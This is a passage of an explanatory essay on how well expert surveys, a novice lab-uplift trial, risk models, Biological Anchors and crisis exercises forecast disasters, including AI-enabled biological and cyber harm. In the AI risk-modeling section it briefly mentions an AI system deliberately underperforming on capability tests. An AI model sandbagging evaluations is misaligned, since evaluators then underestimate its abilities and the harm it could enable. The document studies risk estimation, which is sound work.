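The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues covered 13 possible AI capabilities. The median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 0.3%, rising to about 1.5% if AI had any one of several of these capabilities. One of those several was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers.

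Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test is hard even for specialists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8% overall and did better than 94% of the virologists on matched questions.

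The conditional forecasts implied that estimates of the risk should then have risen about fivefold, but apparently they did not. When Parry and colleagues put a very similar question to 77 people several months later, the median was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have heard about o3's result. Others may have decided, once AI could pass the test, that passing it meant less than they had thought. Still, the conditional forecasts seem to have been a poor guide to how estimates later changed.

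The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. The median expert estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Nobody has tested these figures either, and they come from the same people who misjudged when AI would pass the virology test.

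### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt standard molecular biology tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest could use only the internet. The researchers supplied equipment and materials but almost no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

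Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2-fold |
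| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3-fold |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3-fold |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8-fold |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least accurate, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

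The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed even without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it once was. Of all the groups in the table, they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. The superforecasters were the better guide to the final success rate, but there was less reason to prefer them for estimating how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

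The trial is strong evidence that the predicted success rates were too high. If each person with AI had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. At the 16% predicted by superforecasters, it would be 0.4%. Hong and colleagues also overestimated the success rates when they chose the size of the trial, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

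The trial had only nine successes in total, so it is much weaker evidence about the proportional effect of AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and the twofold benefit that superforecasters expected is still possible.

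The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. In other respects the trial was easier than real life, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI systems could do.

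### Too low on tests, too high on practice

Experts in biology and biosecurity underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other. They expected it to take at least five more years to match top virologists on a written test, but it did so within months. They then expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. The two surveys may not have included the same people, but both groups came from similar fields, and the superforecasters erred in the same directions.

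A likely reason is that a written test leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can often spot a wrong answer from an AI system. Beginners may not know what to ask, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that even tests designed to capture practical skills miss many real-world complications.

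Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The forecasters were in much the same position as the novices without AI, since they too were judging its usefulness without having used it in the laboratory.

Opposite errors can cancel out in a final estimate. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon have some dangerous knowledge, and a 50% chance that this knowledge would make a beginner competent. The combined probability is 10%. If the true figures are 100% and 10%, the combined probability is still 10%, even though both of the expert's estimates were badly wrong. An overall estimate of catastrophic risk could be about right for the same reason, so it is more useful to ask experts about each step and test the steps separately.

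Of the 65 respondents who answered again three months later, after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. That group is too small, and the cutoff of 15 too arbitrary, to show that accurate forecasters give lower estimates of the risk.

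The range of answers also narrowed noticeably, unlike in the tournament, where months of argument had little effect. New data may be more persuasive than debate, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which can narrow the range by itself.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the estimates would change if a later trial found a large effect, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median risk estimate would then rise to 0.7%. Respondents did not expect such a result soon. Having seen the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Respondents were assuming slow improvement from the latest known figure, much like the forecasters whose predictions of AI test scores turned out to be too low.

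## How do computer models estimate risk, and how have they fared?

Engineers have long preferred to estimate each step of a disaster separately and let a computer combine the results. The standard method is *probabilistic risk assessment*. Its record is unusually informative because nuclear reactors and space shuttles later had the accidents whose probability people had estimated. Models of economic growth and AI progress are also old enough for researchers to check some of their inputs.

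### From component failures to a disaster

An assessment begins with an *event tree*. The analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as a power cut at a reactor, and lists the safety systems that should respond. The tree splits at each system into one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives that path's probability, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in damage gives the total probability of damage.

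Whole safety systems rarely fail, so analysts usually have to estimate the probability of failure from how often the parts fail. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". Suppose a cooling system needs its pump and at least one of two valves, so it fails if the pump breaks or both valves stick. If the parts fail independently and each valve sticks 20% of the time, both stick 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the pump breaks 6% of the time, the probability that the system fails is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 10%.

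These inputs are uncertain too. In *Monte Carlo sampling*, a computer draws a value for every input from its plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty about the inputs affects the result.

### Three failures in a row

Suppose a plant loses mains power once every ten years, and a serious accident follows only if three backup systems all fail. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of power cuts, so a serious accident happens once every 10,000 years.

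Now suppose that a flood sometimes knocks out all three backups at once. If c is the share of power cuts that come with a flood, and q is the probability that a backup fails for reasons of its own, then:

Probability that one backup fails = c + (1 − c) × q

Probability that all three fail = c + (1 − c) × q³

The table keeps the first probability at 10% throughout and changes only the share of failures that have a common cause.

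| Power cuts that come with a flood | All three backups fail | Serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Once in 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Once in 5,100 years |
| 1% | 1.1% | Once in 930 years |
| 5% | 5.0% | Once in 200 years |

If a flood occurs in one of every hundred power cuts, the accident becomes almost 11 times as likely. Engineers who tested the backups one at a time would not notice the increase, because each still fails 10% of the time.

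Errors in the estimates can also share a cause. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the true failure probability of each of the three backups is within a factor of three of 10%. If the three errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. If all three figures come from the same flawed handbook or the same overconfident expert, the uncertainty is a factor of 27.

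### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the first large assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Sixty people worked on it over three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. For core melt, that would mean between once in 4,000 and once in 100,000 years.

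American reactors of the relevant types had then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. That record alone was compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year, since reactors with that rate would still have a 5% chance of running for 200 reactor-years without a melt. Almost all the confidence in the lower figure therefore had to come from the trees.

The NRC later appointed a group to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because the team had handled common causes poorly, which made accidents look less likely, but had also given operators no credit for improvising,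 which made accidents look more likely. They also wrote that nobody can prove an event tree is complete.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated several of these problems. It disabled supposedly independent safety systems together, yet fire was not among the important causes of accidents in the study. The last four pressure-relief valves failed five and a half hours into the fire because the air tank they shared had run out. When Rasmussen's team analysed the incident, they treated this failure as a matter of chance. On that assumption, there was a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had travelled 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

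Defenders of the study also thought its error bars were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the power industry's research institute, concluded that the 1975 estimate was probably 12 times too high but that its error bars were 13 times too small.

In January 1979, the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, though it still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs or accident sequences. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study's list of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of the total probability. According to an official NRC history, the study had drawn attention to both small leaks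 and operator error, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this.

### Counting the meltdowns

In *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, the physicist M.V. Ramana counts severe accidents at five commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The rate estimated in 1975 implies 0.75 accidents over the same number of reactor-years. How far off that estimate was depends on what counts as a separate accident, for example whether the three Fukushima reactors count as one or three.

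| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Fukushima as one accident, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |

Chernobyl could be left out because its Soviet design was unlike anything in the American study, although a strict comparison would then also leave out the operating years of all other reactors with designs unlike those in the study. The three meltdowns at Fukushima could be counted as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all. But a model that treats neighbouring reactors as independent would miss this kind of disaster. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes accidents at several reactors on one site among the risks a full assessment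 must cover.

The counts suggest that the 1975 estimate was too low by a factor of about three to seven, though two of the three observed rates fall within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed. Broader definitions of core damage give a rate as high as 1 in 1,400 reactor-years, according to Ramana. But a count made soon after a disaster overstates the long-run rate, and the world's reactors have since run for several thousand reactor-years without another meltdown.

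*Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) distinguishes counting accidents at whole nuclear plants from risk assessment, which combines accident scenarios with data on components. Counting includes accidents with causes that no analyst thought to model, but it does not distinguish old reactors from new ones. Risk assessment can account for a better pump or a higher sea wall, but only in the accidents the analyst has imagined.

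Newer estimates are even harder to check. According to Ramana, the manufacturers of two recent designs estimate that core damage would occur about once every 1.6 million reactor-years in one design and once every two million in the other. At the first rate, 400 reactors would be expected to run for 4,000 years before one suffered core damage. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the 1978 review group, had doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate far below the limit set by operating experience.

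### The Space Shuttle

After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

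The managers could have consulted a base rate. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Near misses also reassured managers. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through, and some at NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

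At the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used a full probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of past flights. They found that the risk per flight had fallen over 30 years from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, and most of the reduction came from changes NASA made after the two disasters. If the analysis is right, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early flights. But at a risk of about 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the analysis overstated the danger.

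The engineers' estimate was much better than the managers', although neither came from a full model. Models became more useful as flights revealed which parts were dangerous. A technology whose first failure is an irreversible disaster would not provide that information.

### World3 and the limits to growth

Engineers can test the parts of a reactor or a shuttle, but *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT, applied computer modelling to the whole world. Their model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. For example, industry uses up resources, scarcer resources cost more to extract, and less money is left to invest in industry. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, growth continued into the twenty-first century, and then industrial output and population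 collapsed. The book presented its runs as descriptions of how the system tends to behave, and as predictions only in a very limited sense.

Graham Turner compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with newer data. The best fits were a scenario with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both, growth stops within a couple of decades of 2020.

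These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because scenarios with very different endings can look almost identical for decades. Suppose one quantity grows by 3% a year and another starts at the same rate but slows as it approaches a ceiling 100 times its starting level. After 30 years they differ by less than 2%, but after 150 years the first is almost twice the second. Thirty years of data would fit both curves. Similarly, a good fit to the growth phase of World3 is little evidence of whether a collapse will follow. Some of the data are also only rough proxies for the model's variables. Turner, for example, used atmospheric carbon dioxide to represent all persistent pollution.

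Economists objected to World3's structure from the start. William Nordhaus described an earlier version by Jay Forrester as "measurement without data", and argued that it ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material or find a substitute. A group at the University of Sussex found that collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving resource supplies and pollution control by one or two per cent a year. World3's supporters reply that technology cannot improve for ever on a finite planet and that its benefits often arrive too late. Data from the growth phase cannot settle the dispute, because it is over an assumption about the future.

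### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) estimated when AI would be able to transform the economy. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, compared two quantities. One was the computing power needed to train such a system, which Cotra estimated from several biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain. The other was the *effective compute* available each year, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If R is the amount required, E the amount available now and g the factor by which it grows each year, the simplest version of the calculation is:

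Years until the system is possible = log(R/E) / log(g)

The model's median date was in the early 2050s. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed which inputs had been wrong, using a comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. They were roughly right about spending and the price of computing. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

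Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mostly on a single study of how much computing it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because progress on a narrow, well-defined task might be unusually fast. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this one. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

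The formula shows how much this one input matters. If the gap between R and E is a factor of a trillion, the waiting time is:

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with the study's 68% instead of 30% | 4.7 | 18 |
| Measured | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra's downward adjustment therefore explains less of the error than the choice of study does. An error in the biological comparisons would have mattered much less, since making the requirement R ten times larger adds only one year at the measured growth rate. Yet critics had concentrated on how strange those comparisons were.

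When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten sees this as a success for the model's structure. That is partly fair, since AI has continued to improve as computing power has grown. But its review judged the new date by its agreement with other current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

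One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten article suspected that social pressure had influenced the model's date. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, other inputs might have changed to keep the date respectable. Someone replied that only one suitable study existed, so there was little freedom to choose. The commenter answered that Cotra's later revision brought the date forward through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The model evidently had enough adjustable parts to support a range of dates, but this does not show that anyone adjusted them to produce a preferred date.

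The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the model's uncertainty was too small because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

### Models of harm from AI

Current models of AI risk take their structure from nuclear safety. Murray and colleagues model AI-assisted cybercrime by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimate the risk without AI from historical cases. Then, for each step of an attack, they choose a related benchmark and rank its tasks by difficulty. For about five of these tasks, experts using the IDEA protocol estimate how likely criminals would be to complete the step if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. The researchers join these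 estimates into a curve, which they use to convert a new system's benchmark score into a probability.

The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it picks one expert at random and uses that expert's estimates for every input, which avoids combining one person's view of attackers with another's incompatible view of defences. The output is a distribution that shows, for example, the probability that yearly damage will exceed a given sum. A regulator could compare this probability with a legal limit, like the aviation rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete one model, so the team is also testing language models as substitutes.

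An invented example shows how sensitive such a model can be to its inputs. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. Four successful attacks at $5 million each cause $20 million in damage. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each step a quarter more likely to succeed, the damage rises to $78 million. Without AI, the model would still give $76 million if the experts had overestimated all six inputs by a quarter.

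To test their process, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot large errors, but the test involved only one person and does not show that the other nine figures were right.

The team acknowledges that the model gives no probability to routes to success that are missing from the tree. It also acknowledges that the model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. The tests may be the most serious source of error shared by the estimates. If they understate an AI system's abilities, because the testers did not draw them out fully or because the system deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on the scores will be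 too low.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the 2026 report of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the failure to account for shared causes as a general weakness of risk models. Most current models treat inputs as independent, even though a system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the connections quickly becomes unmanageable, because five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten have 45. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more precise while requiring experts to guess more numbers.

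Models that cover only a few attack scenarios leave out the risk from all the others, so several participants thought current results were best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. Most models also assume that defenders do not adapt, when in practice attackers and defenders react to each other within hours.

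Nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they describe, which the models are meant to help prevent. The workshop's partial answer was to test individual steps, for example with trials that compare people with and without AI. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before such trials take place. One of their models already predicts that once AI systems master a particular benchmark, a type of ransomware attack will increase enough for security firms to notice. Even if attacks do increase, it will be hard to isolate the cause because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

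The report also recommends building several models with different structures. If their estimates of the total damage differ but they all rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, a government can act on that ranking. Matching results are less reassuring if all the models rely on the same experts' judgements or the same benchmarks.

### When the inputs are opinions

A model can still make opinions more consistent. A fault tree would rule out the contradiction in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median probability of disaster was higher for loss of control alone than for all future AI advances. If someone puts the overall risk at 1% but their estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.01%, they also have to explain the difference. They may have overestimated the total or be thinking of a route to disaster that the tree leaves out.

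*Sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes, which shows where better information would help most. In the cybercrime example, doubling any input doubles the damage. If experts agree on the cost of an attack to within 20% but disagree tenfold about the number of attackers, researchers should start by counting attackers. The method works only if the ranges are wide enough. Varying algorithmic progress in Cotra's model between 20% and 70% a year, for example, would not have shown what happens at 200%.

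A million Monte Carlo runs give a smoother curve than a thousand but add no evidence, because every run draws on the same few experts' estimates. The laboratory trial with 153 novices did add evidence, because it measured one step that biologists had previously had to guess.

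## What do war games, crisis exercises and scenarios foresee?

War games and crisis exercises can expose a shortage of masks, or a dispute over who is in charge, before a real emergency does. The organisers choose the emergency, so these exercises cannot show how likely it is. Written scenarios have the same limitation, and their detail can make an improbable future seem likely.

### How an exercise works

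Organisers of a crisis exercise choose the crisis and assign roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. At the start, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

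The players discuss what to do, and the organisers then add new information, called an *inject*, such as a second attack or a leak to the press. Umpires decide what the players' choices lead to, which is called *adjudication*, and may use fixed rules, dice or their own judgement. A facilitator keeps the discussion moving, sometimes while playing a role. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes American crisis games in which the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Afterwards, the players drop their roles for a debrief, and the organisers write an after-action report.

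In a tabletop exercise people only talk. In a *functional exercise* they carry out parts of their real jobs, such as sending requests for supplies, but the disaster is imaginary.

Players often find moves that the designers overlooked, because each is trying to protect their own side. They also discover gaps in authority when two of them give conflicting orders or wait for each other to act. A single run is enough to find such a gap, since anyone can check it afterwards by consulting the law or a warehouse inventory.

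A single run is not enough to estimate a probability. If an outcome occurs in a share p of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in all n runs is pⁿ. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one crisis. An outcome that occurs in only 47% of possible runs would still have a 5% chance of appearing in all four. Even a thousand runs would show only how often such players make a given choice under these rules once this crisis has begun.

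### Can role-playing predict real decisions?

In 1999 New Zealand's government split its state-owned electricity generator into three companies. A competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The results contradicted the executives' beliefs about the market, so the executives ignored the results. They later learned, to their detriment, that the simulations had been right.

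*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested whether this was more than an anecdote. It used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a company's investment decision and a drug company's response to evidence against one of its products. Participants received a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions, one of which the real parties had made. Some chose the most likely decision using their unaided judgement. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, made their choices by email.

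The role-players, mostly students, each received one role and met the other characters in their group. In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they did not agree within 30 minutes. Players could improvise as long as they stayed in character. The group's final decision counted as its forecast.

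| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Proposed deal between a manufacturer and a retailer | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
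| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Unaided judges did about as well as chance. Role-play was right more than twice as often, and in five of the six conflicts most role-playing groups reached the real decision. One likely reason is that people absorb the interests of the side they play. In an earlier experiment that Green cites, participants read identical papers about a legal dispute, but their estimates of a fair judgement differed depending on whether they were told they would represent the complainant or the defendant. This bias makes people poor neutral judges, but it may help them act as a real party to the dispute would.

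The game theorists' advantage over the unaided judges came almost entirely from the drug company conflict, the only one in which one side was absent. Without it, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the unaided judges 27%, according to *Role Play Works*. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. The game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%.

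The game theorists may have been capable of better forecasts. Green wrote to 558 people and received forecasts from 21, who spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Some of their explanations contained little game theory. But those who spent longer or had more experience did hardly any better. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design favoured the game theorists. Armstrong supplied much of the role-play data, so he is not an independent critic.

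A more serious limitation for unprecedented risks is that participants chose from a list of outcomes someone had already worked out, so the experiments did not test whether role-playing reveals possibilities that nobody has thought of. The experiments also started from real conflicts. Green's results are a good reason to role-play how two governments would negotiate after an AI accident, but they don't help estimate the chance of the accident.

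### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise about a new strain of bird flu. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The table compares some findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) with what happened within months.

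| Finding in 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not direct other departments | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over coordination in March |
| FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because a pandemic was not legally a "major disaster" | The president approved major disaster declarations for every state, which opened the fund |
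| HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new virus was identified | Congress approved a first $8.3 billion in early March, about eight weeks after scientists identified the virus |
| The country could not make or import enough masks and other supplies | Hospitals ran short, and states bid against each other |
| States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion | Almost all schools closed within about two weeks, and many stayed closed for months |

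The findings on supplies and leadership were accurate and important. The finding about the disaster fund identified a real legal doubt, but the government resolved it quickly once it had to. HHS also judged that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had communicated successfully with the public, but in 2020 the CDC reversed its advice on whether healthy people should wear masks. None of the key findings anticipated the most damaging early failure, the faulty test kits that the CDC sent to laboratories in February. An exercise can easily miss such a problem if everyone assumes the test works.

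HHS had almost no time to act on the findings. The official in charge signed the report's introduction on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, when the virus was already spreading.

In October 2016, more than three years before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and warned in particular about the capacity of social care. Care homes suffered very badly in 2020. The UK's COVID-19 Inquiry later heard that much of the follow-up work was unfinished, partly because officials had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

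Cygnus began with the virus already widespread, so the players had to cope with mass illness and death rather than decide whether to stop the spread through mass testing or a national lockdown, the central question of early 2020. Alice, a smaller British exercise held the same year as Cygnus, involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it attracted much less attention.

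Event 201 looks the most prophetic, though its organisers said it was not a forecast. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation simulated a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, which they chose because earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made one plausible. In the scenario, the virus killed 65 million people in 18 months, and no vaccine was available in the first year. The World Health Organization estimates that the real pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in two years, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines within 12 months.

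People remember Event 201 because a coronavirus pandemic followed, but far fewer remember Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States that never happened. Suppose organisers run 20 exercises on different threats, and each has an independent 10% chance of resembling some later event. The chance that at least one will look prescient is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, even if the organisers have no special insight. A fair assessment would start with a list of every exercise held in a given period, but nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

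Judging what an exercise adds also requires a comparison with what people could have predicted without it. HHS designed Crimson Contagion around lessons from the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. Someone who had read the reports on those emergencies could probably have predicted confusion over leadership and funding. The exercise was more useful for details that only emerge when people do the work. For example, HHS and FEMA kept information in incompatible systems, and both sent briefings to the White House, so nobody was sure which was official.

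### AI crisis games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players lead governments and technology companies that are developing ever more powerful AI. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported several recurring patterns: races between the players were destabilising, international agreements emerged but were hard to keep, and cybersecurity often became critical.

The races are weak evidence about the real world, because the designers built the game to simulate a race. The fragile agreements are somewhat more informative, since players could choose whether to make and keep them. But the game's rules also determine how easily players can detect each other's cheating. Facilitators decide what happens next, and their recollections of the patterns may reflect what they expected to see.

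RAND's crisis games start later, after something has already gone wrong. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. Each run lasted two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 119 people took part in ten sessions on AI-generated biological threats, including a virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

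If every group in such a game demands better disease surveillance, this shows what officials want after being told that AI has created a virus, but it is not evidence that AI will create one. A two-hour discussion is also unlikely to expose the kind of practical failure seen during the four-day Crimson Contagion exercise, because nobody has to log in to a system or place an order.

Organisers could measure how much their own assumptions affect the results by randomly giving groups different versions of the same crisis, as AI Impacts did with its survey questions. One version might identify who caused the disaster and another might leave it unclear. Recommendations that groups make in both versions would depend less on that detail. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now describes hundreds of simulations, so there should be enough groups to try this.

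### Language models as players

Language models can play a game hundreds of times at little cost, which makes it easier to estimate how often an outcome occurs. But those frequencies describe how the models behave, and people may behave differently.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 nuclear crisis games. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could bluff by signalling one thing and doing another. No model surrendered or withdrew, even when it was losing badly.

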